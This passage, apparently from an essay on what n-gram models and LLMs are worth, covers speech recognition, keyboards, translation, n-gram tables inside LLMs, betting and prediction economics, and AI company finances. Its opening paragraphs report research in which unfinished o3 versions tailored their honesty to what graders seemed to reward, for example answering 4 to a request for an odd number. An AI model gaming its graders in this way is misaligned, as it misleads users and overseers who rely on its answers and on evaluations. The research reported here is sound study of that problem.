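The late version's honesty depended mostly on what it believed the grader wanted. The same trend appeared in coding style, averaged over 14 tests, while preferences between other authorities, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, changed comparatively little. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), the researchers' summary of the work, gives a simpler example. A user asked a late version for a random odd number, but stray text in the prompt indicated that a grader would reward even ones, and the model answered 4.

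These were unfinished models, so the percentages do not describe the o3 that customers used. Safety training may reduce the problem, but Højmark and colleagues warn that it could simply teach a model what graders reward in safety tests. A good score on such a test would then be weak evidence of how the model behaves when nobody is grading it.

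## What n-gram models have been used and paid for

Hardly anyone has paid for text that an n-gram model produced by itself, but for decades companies built n-gram models into speech recognisers, translation systems and phone keyboards. In these products, the content came from a voice, a foreign sentence or taps on a screen, and the n-gram model only helped choose between possible interpretations. For example, a speech recogniser could transcribe the number of days a contract allowed for payment without the n-gram model containing that information, because the speaker had said the number.

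### Choosing the best transcription

A speech recogniser looks for the sentence *W* that is most probable given the recorded sound *X*. Bayes' rule turns this into a product of two probabilities, divided by the probability of the sound. Since the sound is the same for every candidate sentence, the recogniser can ignore the division:

best transcription = the W with the highest P(X | W) × P(W)

The first factor comes from an acoustic model and measures how well the sound fits the words. The second comes from the n-gram model and measures how likely the words are. Developers could estimate the two separately, which helped because ordinary text is far more plentiful than transcribed recordings.

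In practice, engineers take logarithms and give the n-gram model a weight, α:

score(W) = log P(X | W) + α log P(W)

The weight is usually well above 1. Acoustic models of this kind treat short, successive slices of sound as independent evidence, although neighbouring slices are much alike, so their probabilities come out too extreme. Suppose someone says "it was a grey day", and a slight pause makes the sound fit "it was a grade A" better by a factor of 10^20. The n-gram model favours the correct sentence by a factor of 1,000, which is far too little to change the result. With α set to 10, its factor becomes 1,000^10, or 10^30, and the correct sentence wins. (The figures are invented.)

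*Statistical Modelling in Continuous Speech Recognition (CSR)* (Young, 2001) names n-grams and hidden Markov models as the techniques underlying the recognisers of the time, which were already good enough for large-vocabulary transcription and spoken dialogues. A hidden Markov model is a Markov chain whose states must be inferred from their output, in this case sound, so both halves of such a recogniser were Markov models. In 2007, almost all large-vocabulary recognisers were still based on hidden Markov models (Gales and Young, 2007, *The Application of Hidden Markov Models in Speech Recognition*).

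The lecture slides *Language Modeling and the Noisy Channel* apply the same formula to scanned print, handwriting and translation. A French-to-English system treats the French sentence as a garbled version of an English one. It estimates P(French | English) from pairs of phrases in existing translations, and the n-gram model gives higher scores to English that reads well. The enormous tables that Brants and colleagues built at Google did this second job. According to the slides, the best systems for all these tasks are now neural from end to end.

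### Google's keyboard

Phone keyboards need a language model because typing on a small screen is inaccurate. *Neural Search Space in Gboard Decoder* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) cites an error rate of 8 to 9% per letter without correction. If errors were independent, more than a third of five-letter words would contain at least one. Gboard, Google's keyboard, therefore combines a language model's score for a word with a score for how well the taps fit its letters. It does the same when users glide a finger from letter to letter, because words such as "vampire" and "value" leave similar trails.

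Gboard also suggests the next word before the user has typed any of it. This is closer to text generation, because there are no taps yet to narrow the choice. *Federated Learning for Mobile Keyboard Prediction* (Hard, Rao and colleagues, 2018) compared Gboard's n-gram model with a small neural network on this task. The n-gram model used Katz smoothing and stored 1.25 million sequences of up to five words. The network was a type of LSTM that had 1.4 million parameters and took up 1.4 megabytes on the phone.

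| | N-gram model | Neural network | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| First suggestion correct, logged text | 13.0% | 16.4% | 26% |
| One of three suggestions correct, logged text | 22.1% | 27.0% | 22% |
| First suggestion correct, live users | 5.24% | 5.82% | 11% |
| One of three suggestions correct, live users | 11.05% | 13.75% | 24% |
| Suggestions that live users tapped | 2.13% | 2.35% | 10% |

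The live scores are lower partly because they include times when people opened the keyboard and typed nothing. The network outperformed the n-gram model even though its vocabulary was only 10,000 words, against the n-gram model's 164,000. It also had no access to the user's typing history or contacts, which the n-gram system used.

A longer context can't explain much of the gain, because the logged sentences averaged 4.1 words and a 5-gram model already uses four words of context. Better-matched training text explains some of it. The network in the table was trained by *federated learning*, in which phones train the network on their owners' text and send only the parameter changes back to the company. Hard and colleagues also trained an identical network on a server, using logged snippets. On text from users' phones, the n-gram model's first suggestion was right 12.5% of the time, compared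 with 15.0% for the server-trained network and 15.8% for the federated one. About a quarter of the total gain therefore came from changing the network's training method and text, although the margins of error are wide. The rest came from a mix of generalisation and other differences in training, which can't be separated because the researchers did not retrain the n-gram model.

Gboard had more than 5 billion downloads by 2022, when Suliman and Leith extracted the network from the app for *Two Models are Better than One*.

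The keyboard nevertheless kept using an n-gram model to interpret taps. Users expect a key press to have a visible effect within about 20 milliseconds, and in that time the keyboard has to score many possible words. In *Federated Learning of N-gram Language Models* (2019), Chen, Suresh and colleagues met this limit by converting a neural network into an n-gram table. They generated sentences with the network and, wherever a given context occurred, added up the probabilities the network assigned to each next word.

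Suppose the generated sentences contain "New" three times. The network gives "York" a probability of 0.9 after "She flew to New", 0.6 after "We love New" and almost zero after "Happy New". The average, 0.5, becomes the starting estimate for "York" after "New". A second step adjusts the whole table, including its backoff, to match the network's predictions as closely as possible. This method uses all the probabilities the network calculated, while ordinary counting would use only the words that happened to come next. But a bigram table still can't distinguish "Happy New" from "flew to New".

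In live tests, the converted table raised the accuracy of the top prediction from 10.03% to 10.52% in US English and from 8.55% to 9.66% in Brazilian Portuguese. Some of the gain probably came from better-matched training data, since the original tables were built from centrally logged text. A table can therefore store at least part of what a network learns, and looking it up is fast.

Zhang and colleagues put a neural network into the part of Gboard that interprets taps. Before each word, the network calculates probabilities for 30,000 words, and the software keeps the 1,000 to 5,000 most likely. The keyboard still uses single-word frequencies for the 140,000 dictionary words that the network doesn't cover. In tests with millions of users, the share of words that people went back and changed fell by between 0.26% (US English) and 1.19% (British English). Decoding took 17 to 28% longer.

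These reductions are relative to a share of only 4.5 to 7%. At a share of 5%, they amount to one to six fewer corrections per 10,000 words. Zhang and colleagues consider any reduction above 0.1% significant for a product that engineers have tuned for a decade. Zhang and colleagues attribute the small gain in US English partly to its stronger starting point, a table already converted from a neural network. The keyboard also identifies most words from taps alone, so a better language model has few mistakes left to correct.

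### Google Translate

Translation gained much more from neural models. *Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (2016) describes the system that replaced the phrase-based one behind Google Translate. The new system uses one large network to calculate P(next token | source sentence, translation so far), so it needs no separate n-gram model.

Google asked people fluent in both languages to rate translations from 0 (nonsense) to 6 (perfect). The test used 500 sentences from Wikipedia and news sites for each pair of languages:

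| | Phrase-based system | Neural system | Human translators | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English to Spanish | 4.89 | 5.43 | 5.50 | 87% |
| French to English | 5.05 | 5.34 | 5.40 | 83% |
| Chinese to English | 3.69 | 4.26 | 4.64 | 60% |
| English to Chinese | 4.04 | 4.59 | 4.99 | 58% |

The researchers summarise this as roughly 60% fewer translation errors, but the last column actually shows how much of the ratings gap between the old system and human translators the new system closed. The test used isolated sentences, which are easier to translate than long documents.

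The improvement looked smaller on standard scores. On a public English-to-French test, the best phrase-based system scored 37.0 BLEU and a group of eight neural models scored 40.35. Human ratings rose from 3.87 to 4.46, closing over 60% of the gap to human translators, who scored 4.82. Google then used reinforcement learning to raise the BLEU score to 41.16, but the human rating stayed about the same, at 4.44. Google left this step out of the production tests because it might have improved only the BLEU score.

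The network replaced the whole system, so the gain can't be credited to better language modelling alone. The phrase-based system had to translate fragments and fit them together, whereas the network could use the full source sentence when choosing each word.

### Markov text by itself

Markov text has been used on its own where its main reader is a program. Spammers have used it to fill web pages around links that they want search engines to count, and to get emails past filters that classify messages by their words. A bigram generator suits this because its output has roughly the same word and word-pair frequencies as its source. It can produce any number of different pages, and each word takes only a table lookup. The spammer earns money from the links or from whatever the email sells, and the text itself is worth nothing.

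Website owners use the same trick against companies that collect training text for LLMs. Nepenthes, a program released in January 2025, serves crawlers an endless maze of pages that link only to each other, and can fill them with Markov text, to waste the crawler's time and perhaps spoil the data. Low cost matters because the owner earns nothing from these pages. A company could filter out much of this text by running a neural language model over it, because the sentences do not follow from one another and giving the model more context would barely lower its loss.

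### N-gram tables inside LLMs

Researchers at DeepSeek and Peking University designed Engram, the lookup table in *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup*, to stop networks from using computation on fixed phrases. An ordinary transformer needs about six layers to recognise "Diana, Princess of Wales", for example. Its vector for "Wales" represents a country in the first two layers, a royal title a few layers later, and Diana only in the sixth. A table could link the phrase to Diana in one step.

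Engram works as follows at each position in the text:

1. It replaces each token with a standard form, so that versions of a word with different capitals or spacing share an entry. This shrinks a vocabulary of 128,000 by 23%.
2. It takes the last two tokens and the last three tokens, which gives a 2-gram and a 3-gram.
3. It converts each of them into row numbers with *hash functions*, fixed formulas that scramble a sequence of tokens into a number. About 10^15 different 3-grams are possible, so many of them have to share rows. Engram uses eight hash functions for each length, each with its own table, because two sequences that share a row in one table will rarely share rows in all eight.
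4. It reads a trained vector from each of these rows and joins the vectors together.
5. It multiplies the result by a *gate*, a number between 0 and 1, and adds it to the network's own vector for the current position.

The gate is what makes the table sensitive to the wider context. A simplified formula is:

gate = σ(h · k / √d)

Here *h* is the network's vector for the current position, which already contains information from earlier text. The vector *k* is calculated from the table entry, *d* is the length of the two vectors, and σ is the function that turned reward differences into probabilities for InstructGPT. The gate is 0.95 when the value in brackets is 3 and 0.05 when it is −3. The entry for "hot dog" probably represents the food, so the network should have learned to keep the gate nearly closed when those words appear in a story about a pet on a summer afternoon. In the trained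 model, the gate opened at the end of names and set phrases such as "Alexander the Great" and "By the way".

The researchers then asked how much of a network's capacity should go into the table. They used a *mixture of experts*, a network with many specialised parts, called experts, that activates only a few for each token. The inactive experts hold spare parameters, which add capacity without adding computation. They moved spare parameters from the experts to the table while keeping the total number of parameters and the computation per token fixed.

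The loss was lowest when the table held 20 to 25% of the spare parameters. At about 60%, it was no better than with no table, and beyond that it was worse. The researchers concluded that memory cannot replace computation. A lookup returns the same vectors whenever the last three tokens are the same, so the rest of the network still has to compute what they mean in a particular text. The improvement at the best setting was small. In the larger of two experiments, the loss fell from 1.7248 to 1.7109, which lowers perplexity by 1.4%.

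Test scores rose more noticeably. The researchers trained two models with 26.7 billion parameters on the same 262 billion tokens, and in one of them they replaced 17 of the 72 selectable experts with a table of 5.7 billion parameters:

| | Experts only | Experts and table |
|---|---|---|
| Loss on the Pile | 1.960 | 1.950 |
| Exam questions (MMLU) | 57.4% | 60.4% |
| Trivia questions (TriviaQA) | 48.8% | 50.7% |
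| Varied reasoning tasks (BBH) | 50.9% | 55.9% |
| Programming (HumanEval) | 37.8% | 40.8% |
| Mathematics (MATH) | 28.3% | 30.7% |

Surprisingly, reasoning improved more than trivia. The researchers' explanation is that the table handles routine processing that the early layers would otherwise do, leaving more layers for everything else. As evidence, they found that the fifth layer of the model with a table was most similar to about the twelfth layer of the model without one. The table also seems to free attention for distant text. On a test of finding several facts in a long document, the score rose from 84.2% without the table to 97.0% with it, even when the two models had the same pretraining loss.

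When the researchers switched off the table in the finished model, it kept only 29 to 44% of its scores on factual tests but 81 to 93% on reading comprehension. This suggests that the table stored much of the model's factual knowledge, although removing a part the network has learned to rely on can also lower scores by disrupting the rest of the network.

Later work supports the basic result but not all of the gains. In *Lngram* (2026), Zheng, Xia and colleagues trained 2-billion-parameter models and found that Engram raised the average score on five tests by about 0.8 points. Their own version, which looks up patterns in the network's internal vectors instead of the tokens, raised it by 1.4 points. Both models with tables used slightly more computation per token than the model without one.

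*On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* reports that Alibaba's Qwen team ran the fixed-size comparison too. The loss was again lowest with a quarter of the parameters in n-gram tables, but test scores showed no clear improvement over experts alone. Scores did improve when the team added tables without removing experts. In one such experiment, the average over nine tests rose from 45.4% to 47.9%. Making the tables four times larger kept lowering the loss, but most scores, apart from those on Chinese tests, levelled off or fluctuated. The two teams used different networks and training data, so it is hard to say why only DeepSeek's model clearly benefited from replacing some experts with a table.

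The stronger case for these tables may be that they cost little to run. The row numbers depend only on the tokens, so software can calculate them in advance and fetch the vectors from a computer's ordinary memory, which costs much less than the memory on an AI chip. In DeepSeek's test, adding a table with 100 billion parameters slowed two smaller models by less than 3%. Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, which came out of the Qwen team's work, has 51 billion parameters in n-gram tables and another 125 billion in the network, of which it activates 6 billion per token.

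Some of the benefit may not require a table. *NGM* (Qu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) averaged the existing vectors of the last few tokens and added the result to the network's internal vector whenever the two pointed in similar directions. This required no training and stored nothing new, yet it raised the average score across ten tests by 1.0 to 1.7 points in six models with up to 8 billion parameters.

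### Drafting text for an LLM to check

N-grams can also speed up an LLM without any change to the network. To generate one token, the computer must read all the active parameters from memory, which often takes longer than the arithmetic. Checking several tokens proposed using n-grams takes little more time than generating one, because the computer reads the parameters only once for all of them.

In *n-gram drafting*, the software searches the context for an earlier occurrence of the last few tokens and copies what came next, much as Shannon did with his book. Suppose a programmer asks an LLM to rename a variable in a long file. Most of the new file repeats the old one, so after each unchanged phrase the software can propose the next five tokens from the original. The LLM calculates its next-token distribution at all five positions in a single pass. The software checks the proposals against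 these distributions, accepts those before the first failure, and takes the next token from the LLM's distribution.

The checking rule keeps the quality unchanged because each token appears exactly as often as it would without drafting. If the LLM gives a proposed token a probability of 0.7, the software accepts it 70% of the time and otherwise draws one of the other tokens in proportion to their probabilities. A bad proposal only wastes some computation.

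The gain depends on how often the output repeats the context. If each of five proposals has an 80% chance of acceptance once the previous ones have passed, a single pass produces 3.7 tokens on average, compared with 1.25 at 20%. Developers can get better proposals on new text by training a small neural module. The one in Qwen3.8-Flash-Next proposes four tokens at a time and averages about 4.1 tokens per pass on conversation, mathematics and programming tests, including the one the main model adds. N-gram drafting needs no training, but it gives almost no speedup on an original story, where few sequences have occurred before.

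## What a prediction is worth to its user, and what it sells for

N-gram drafting makes an LLM cheaper to run, and the owner of the computers can see the saving on a bill. The value of the text is harder to measure because it depends on what someone does with it. In a few activities, however, of which betting is the best known, an exact formula converts a lower prediction loss into money.

### Bets and bits

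In *A New Interpretation of Information Rate*, Kelly (1956) imagined a gambler with a private wire that brings him baseball results while he can still bet on the games. The teams are evenly matched, so a winning bet doubles the stake. If the wire is always right, the gambler bets all his money on every game and doubles it each time.

If the wire is right only with probability *q*, staking everything ruins him at the first wrong tip. Kelly's gambler therefore stakes a fixed fraction *f* of his capital. A win multiplies his capital by 1 + f and a loss by 1 − f, so the long-run number of doublings per bet is:

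G = q log₂(1 + f) + (1 − q) log₂(1 − f)

This is highest when f = 2q − 1, which gives:

G = 1 + q log₂ q + (1 − q) log₂(1 − q)

The right-hand side is Shannon's formula for the information in each tip, so one bit is worth one doubling.

Suppose the wire is right 75% of the time. The gambler stakes half his capital on each bet, so $100 becomes either $150 or $50. *G* is 0.19, so his capital grows by 14% per bet, and after 100 bets each dollar has typically become about $480,000. If the wire is right 90% of the time, he stakes 80% of his capital, and it grows by 44% per bet.

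The result also holds when the odds are uneven. Odds imply a probability for every outcome. If the gambler divides his capital among the outcomes in proportion to his own probabilities, and the bookmaker takes no cut, each result multiplies his capital by his probability for it divided by the probability in the odds. Taking logarithms and averaging gives:

doublings per bet = loss of the odds − loss of the gambler's probabilities

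In the baseball example, even odds have a loss of 1 bit and the gambler's 75% forecasts have a loss of 0.81 bits, and the difference is the same 0.19. *KellyBench* (2026), a test of long-run betting decisions, likewise expresses growth in terms of a bettor's beliefs and the market's odds. Researchers use the loss in this formula to rank language models. Although no bookmaker offers bets on the next word, the earlier rough comparison implies that someone who bet using an LLM's probabilities, against odds set by IBM's trigram model, would multiply their money about 21-fold with every word.

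Overconfidence can lose a gambler money even when most of his predictions are right. If his wire is right 75% of the time but he believes it is right 95% of the time, he will stake 90% of his capital on each bet, and his capital will shrink by about 9% per bet. Anyone who bet on infini-gram's sparse estimates, which are always certain and often wrong, would stake everything each time and soon have nothing, the monetary equivalent of an infinite loss.

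Barron and Cover (1988), in *A Bound on the Financial Value of Information*, extended the result to a stock market, where an investor can split money among any number of shares. Each bit of side information adds at most one doubling of wealth per investment period. An investor who uses a wrong distribution forgoes at most one doubling for each extra bit of loss from using it. An investor who starts without knowing the distribution can still reach the best long-run growth rate if the average extra loss shrinks to zero as data accumulate.

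Better prediction also has an exact value in compression, where each bit of loss removed saves a bit of storage, but that value is small. On the Wikipedia file in Mahoney's benchmark, replacing the Markov program ppmd with transformer-based methods saves 78 megabytes per gigabyte of text. If storage costs two cents per gigabyte per month, that saves about 0.16 cents a month. A gigabyte is around 250 million tokens, so even at a cent per million tokens, running the network over it would cost $2.50. The storage savings would take more than 130 years to cover that cost.

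### Information that changes no decision

Barron and Cover's result gives only an upper limit, and the actual gain can be zero. In one of their examples, an investor can choose between two stocks. The first always returns exactly the money invested. The second returns half or three quarters of it, with equal probability. Learning in advance which of these the second stock will return provides one bit of information but no profit, because the first stock is better either way.

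Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2018) make a similar point about umbrellas in *Prediction Machines*. Knowing the chance of rain doesn't help people who don't know how much they mind getting wet or carrying an umbrella. Suppose that carrying one is a $1 nuisance and getting soaked is as bad as losing $5. Taking the umbrella then makes sense whenever the chance of rain is above 20%. On a day when it rains, raising the forecast from 60% to 95% reduces the loss by 0.66 bits but doesn't change the decision, because the person would take the umbrella at either forecast. On a dry day, lowering the forecast from 22% to 18% reduces the loss by only 0.07 bits, but the person leaves the umbrella at home and avoids the $1 nuisance.

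Even Kelly's exchange rate holds only if the gambler can reinvest his winnings and choose his stakes. If his wife lets him bet only one dollar a week and doesn't let him reinvest his winnings, Kelly notes, he should put the dollar on whatever has the highest expected return. A wire that is right 75% of the time then earns him 50 cents a week on average, and one that is right 90% of the time earns him 80 cents. The better wire carries 2.8 times as much information but is worth only 1.6 times as much to him.

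A bookmaker's cut can wipe out the value of a weak tip. If a winning one-dollar bet pays a profit of only 90 cents, the gambler needs to be right more than 52.6% of the time, so tips that are right 52% of the time are worthless to him. Kelly also considered a general measure of how bad each error is, but objected that it would usually depend on things outside the communication system. The same is true for most users of language models. A wrong digit may matter a great deal in an invoice and hardly at all in a short story, and the next-token distribution doesn't include this information.

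### Judgement, data and the power to act

Two goods are *complements* if people want more of one when the other gets cheaper, as with printers and ink. Agrawal and colleagues treat AI as a fall in the price of prediction, by which they mean using known information to fill in missing information. They argue that judgement complements prediction, so it becomes more valuable as prediction gets cheaper. By judgement they mean working out how good or bad each result of a decision would be.

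The main example is credit card fraud. Suppose that approving a fraudulent payment costs a bank $200 and refusing a legitimate one costs it $10 in customer annoyance. The bank should refuse any payment with a fraud probability above 10/210, or about 5%. If annoyed customers are likely to leave, so that a wrongful refusal costs $100, the threshold rises to 33%. The bank should therefore refuse a payment with a 20% chance of being fraudulent in the first case and approve it in the second, and it couldn't learn which case it was in from a more accurate fraud model.

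*Prediction, Judgment, and Complexity* (2019), by the same economists, analyses how prediction and judgement interact. A café can illustrate the model. Its usual menu earns $100 a day. A new menu would earn either $140 or nothing on warm days, and either $140 or nothing on cold days. In each case, the owner thinks the two amounts are equally likely. Warm and cold days are equally common. The owner can learn from a weather forecast which kind of day it will be, and uses judgement to work out what the new menu would earn on each kind.

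| | Without judgement | With judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Without a forecast | $100 | $110 |
| With a forecast | $100 | $120 |

The forecast is worthless without judgement, because the new menu still earns only $70 on average whatever the weather. With judgement but no forecast, the owner switches only if the new menu would do well on both kinds of day, a one-in-four chance. With both judgement and the forecast, she switches whenever the new menu suits the weather.

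Judgement takes time, however, and Agrawal and colleagues found that this can make prediction and judgement substitutes instead of complements. A forecast lets the café owner think through only the weather that is coming, when she may otherwise have to think through both kinds. If the delay from thinking through one kind loses her a sixth or more of her earnings, she sticks with the usual menu and the forecast is worth nothing. If the delay loses her 6%, the forecast is worth about $13. If it loses her nothing, the forecast is worth only $10, because a fast thinker has less need to be spared the extra work. A related paper, *Exploring the Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), concluded more generally that better prediction raises the return to some kinds of judgement and lowers it for others.

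*Judgement in the Age of Jev* (2026) points out, in discussing this theory, that a decision also needs available actions. A perfect stock tip is worth nothing to someone whose employer forbids trading. Similarly, LLM products became more valuable when developers let them search the web, run programs and edit files, because a correct next step is worth more if the software can carry it out.

In *Comment on "Prediction, Judgment, and Complexity"* (2019), the economist Andrea Prat doubts that organisations know what they want from a prediction. Prat gives the example of a university that uses AI to predict applicants' grades. The university wants graduates who will add to its reputation and finances, but it doesn't know how closely grades relate to that. Applicants, helped by a consulting industry, also change their behaviour once they learn what the program rewards, so using a prediction can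 make it less accurate.

### Objections to treating LLMs as prediction

In Justified Posteriors' podcast interview *Avi Goldfarb on Prediction Machines, O-Ring Tasks*, Avi Goldfarb admitted that he hadn't anticipated how quickly language and coding would become prediction problems. The 2018 book advised managers to look for the prediction problems in their organisations. Goldfarb now thinks he and his co-authors neglected a more important idea, that people find unexpected uses for anything that gets cheap. Cheap arithmetic, for instance, led to digital mail and music, which nobody used to think of as arithmetic.

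Prediction and judgement have also become harder to tell apart, because reward models like the one behind InstructGPT predict which answers people will prefer. This turned part of human judgement into a prediction problem, although *Prediction Machines* held that only humans can provide judgement. Goldfarb accepts that this can happen with enough data, but expects limits where data are scarce or people's tastes change. He also says that a company choosing an AI supplier hands over some of its judgement to that supplier. One healthcare manager he met used to build AI tools and now spends his time choosing among the twenty or more that salespeople offer him each week.

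A more basic objection is that customers rarely use an LLM to find out what is likely to happen, because they want an essay or a program. *Generative AI as Economic Agents* (2024) argues that it is sometimes better to model such a system as an agent that users consult, with its own information and possible actions, and shows that older ways of modeling it are special cases of this one. *Judgement in the Age of Jev* focuses on production instead. If plausible documents become abundant, evaluating them becomes the scarce part of the work.

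In *Generative AI Is Still Just a Prediction Machine* (2024), Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb argue that programs that write and draw are still prediction engines and still depend on good data and judgement. That is true of the mechanism, but an LLM predicts the next token, while the customer is unsure whether the finished code works, and a low loss on next-token prediction doesn't guarantee that it does. Their later model, in *The Economics of Bicycles for the Mind* (2025), is closer to how people use LLMs. It treats AI tools as substitutes for the skill of carrying out a task, and these tools may or may not complement judgement.

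### When using a model pays

The cost of evaluation leads to a simple break-even rule. Let *p* be the probability that an output is right, *V* the value of a right one, *c* the cost of checking it and *r* the cost of running the model. If the check catches every failure, using the model pays when:

pV > c + r

Suppose a correct report is worth $50 to its user, checking it takes $10 worth of time, and the model costs $0.50 to run. Then *p* must exceed 10.50/50, or 21%. Trying again after each failure doesn't change the threshold. If attempts succeed independently, a user who keeps trying until one works spends (*c* + *r*)/*p* on average, which is less than *V* when *p* exceeds (*c* + *r*)/*V*.

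A Markov generator costs almost nothing to run, but its chance of producing a correct report is close to zero, so its user would lose the $10 spent on checking almost every time. Lowering the running cost further wouldn't reduce that loss.

The threshold changes a great deal with the kind of check and the cost of mistakes. If a check catches only a share *d* of failures, and each one it misses costs *L*, the rule becomes:

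pV − (1 − p)(1 − d)L > c + r

| Situation, with V = $50 | Success probability needed |
|---|---|
| $10 check that catches everything, $0.50 to run | 21% |
| The same, but $0.05 to run | 20.1% |
| $10 check that misses one failure in ten, each costing $500 | 60.5% |
| The same, but each missed failure costs $5,000 | 92.8% |
| Automatic check for one cent, $0.50 to run | 1.0% |
| Automatic check for one cent, $0.05 to run | 0.12% |

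When a person has to check the result, a tenfold cut in running cost hardly matters, but raising *p* by ten percentage points is worth $5 per use, ten times what the model costs to run. This helps explain why professionals pay for the best model available even when a slightly worse one is much cheaper.

When output can be checked automatically, success rate matters less and running cost matters more. A program that passes a full set of tests needs little human attention, so a model can fail 99 times out of 100 and still be worth using, and its running cost determines how many attempts the user can afford. If generation is free and each check costs one cent, the user breaks even at one success in 5,000 attempts, or 0.02%. A Markov generator still falls far short of this rate on any long program.

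A sufficiently reliable model can also save the cost of checking its output. If each undetected failure loses $500 and a $10 check catches nine failures in ten, the check costs less than the losses it prevents only while *p* is below 97.8%. Goldfarb asks whether people should behave differently towards a model that is right 99.99% of the time and one that is right 99.9999% of the time. By this arithmetic, they sometimes should. A $10 check that catches every error is worthwhile for the less reliable model if an error would cost more than $100,000, and for the more reliable one only if it would cost more than $10 million. Agrawal and colleagues had already shown in *Exploring the Impact of Artificial Intelligence* that people will leave some decisions to machines even where human input would improve them.

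In practice, users seldom know *p* for their own work. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Our latest work* listed a test of six models on real tasks from the research group's own staff. None met the group's standard for an employee, including the two that led its general ranking of capabilities. A model below that standard can still be worth using under the break-even rule, but high benchmark scores don't give the value of *p* for a particular job.

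### Why the price is lower than the value

If the report is worth $50 to a user and costs $10 to check, a model that succeeds 90% of the time gives the user an average gain of $35 per use, before paying for the model. If there were no other way to get the report, the seller could charge almost $35. But if a rival model succeeds 85% of the time and sells for its running cost of $0.50, the user can gain $32 by using the rival, so the better model's seller can charge at most $3. After its own running cost of $0.50, the seller makes at most $2.50 per use, and the user still gains at least $32.

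The seller's margin therefore depends on its model's lead over the next-best model, not on how useful the model is. If the rival catches up, the price falls towards $0.50 even though the report is worth just as much. Competitors caught up on Markov generators long ago. Any programmer can write one in an afternoon and running it costs almost nothing, so its price would be close to zero even if its output were useful.

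*The Price of Progress* (2025) cites an estimate that the price per token for a given level of ability may be falling by a factor of 10 to 1,000 a year, depending on the level. It also cites estimates that *cost-of-pass*, the average cost of getting one correct answer (the running cost divided by *p*), fell by a factor of 24.5 a year on MATH 500, a set of mathematics problems, and by a factor of 3.23 on problems from the AIME 2024 competition. These tests come with known answers, so checking costs nothing. For a user who spends $10 on each check, the total cost of a correct answer would have fallen by a much smaller factor.

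Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, limit how long a lead lasts. Any hosting company can offer them, so competition pushes their price towards the cost of running them. Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months on its combined index of capabilities. The gap was similar in size to the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

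Open models may be further behind closed ones than public scores suggest. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, put the lag at four to six months on tests with public questions but eight to ten months on private ones. Developers can tune a model to public questions, deliberately or not. A customer's own documents are more like a private test.

A short lead makes it hard to recover the cost of developing a model. Suppose a company spends $2 billion on one and stays ahead of its open-weight rivals for four months. To recover the money in that time, it needs to earn $500 million a month above running costs, or $250 million a month if its lead lasts eight months. Epoch AI concluded from the progress of small open models in 2025 that a fixed level of ability would hardly sustain a market advantage, so companies have to keep improving their models or offer something else,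 such as better integration with customers' software.

### What the laboratories earn and spend

Anthropic's filings for its stock market listing show how much customers will pay and how much of that goes on computing. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) reports revenue of $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, about 14 times as much as a year earlier. The company had 11,900 business customers paying over $100,000 a year, up from 950 in September 2025. For each dollar it spent on computing, it took in less than 70 cents in the last quarter of 2025 and about two dollars in the second quarter of 2026, when revenue was $11.6 billion and computing cost $5.6 billion.

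MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026) reports that revenue rose again, to $16.95 billion, in the third quarter, and that most of it came from customers who pay by the token. These customers pay even for failed attempts. The price per token doesn't depend on what the answer is worth, so a lawyer who uses 10,000 tokens to find a mistake in a $1 million contract pays the same as a student who uses 10,000 tokens on homework.

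In the third quarter, however, Anthropic returned to an operating loss, according to *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). Revenue grew by 46% on the previous quarter, compared with roughly 150% in the quarter before. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the company went from a profit of $974 million to a loss of $567 million. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the quarter. If that figure is comparable with the earlier ones, revenue per dollar of computing fell to about $1.70.

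OpenAI lost far more in 2025. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* reports figures from a leaked audited statement that show revenue of $13.07 billion and costs of $34 billion, or $2.60 in costs for every dollar of sales. Close to half of those costs were payments to Microsoft, OpenAI's largest supplier of computing. The total also includes spending on future models, so the loss doesn't mean that OpenAI sold each answer for less than it cost to produce.

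Computing contracts add another risk. In October, Tully counted $630 billion of agreements in Anthropic's first filing, and the company can't cancel about 70% of them by value. The amended filing a week later listed $895.4 billion in computing commitments, Rijo reports. If open-weight models catch up faster than Anthropic expects, its prices could fall while these payments stay the same. Customers would get more for their money, but the company might be unable to cover its costs.

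Revenue is therefore a poor measure of what LLMs are worth to their users. It leaves out the gain that users keep because competition lowers prices, such as the $32 on each report. It can also overstate the benefit if customers pay for answers with errors they never notice, so economists have to measure the effect on people's work directly.

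## What studies of work show about the value of better models

The studies described here compare LLMs with one another, with professionals or with no AI at all. None made the direct comparison of paying some workers to do tasks with an n-gram generator and others to do the same tasks with an LLM, so what they imply about n-gram generators is an inference. It is a fairly safe inference, because a consultant with a trigram generator would have to delete its output and write the report unaided. A group without AI is therefore a good stand-in for a group with an n-gram generator. Google's keyboard tests did include both kinds of model, but they measured only how well each one suggested and corrected words.

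### An experiment with thirteen models

Merali (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, randomly assigned more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers to work alone or with one of 13 LLMs. Most came from the research platform Prolific, where about 90% of applicants failed the screening. Participants did tasks from their own profession, such as evaluating vendor contracts, analysing a statistical test or making presentation slides. Tasks took about 26 minutes on average.

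Each task paid $15. Graders with more than five years of experience in the field marked the work from 0 to 7. Work graded 5 or higher earned double, and work graded 0 or 1 earned nothing. Pay per minute therefore reflects both speed and quality.

| | Without AI | With AI | Gain | Gain in unadjusted averages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grade | 3.32 | 3.91 | 18% | 16% |
| Base pay per minute | $0.69 | $1.24 | 81% | 50% |
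| Pay per minute with bonuses | $0.73 | $1.79 | 146% | 71% |

The headline figure of 146% comes from a regression that adjusts for profession and task. Its baseline of $0.73 a minute probably describes one reference task, not the average worker. In the unadjusted averages, people earned $1.34 a minute without AI and $2.30 with it, an increase of about 71%. The gain in dollars is about the same either way, but 71% is the safer percentage to quote because random assignment had already made the groups comparable.

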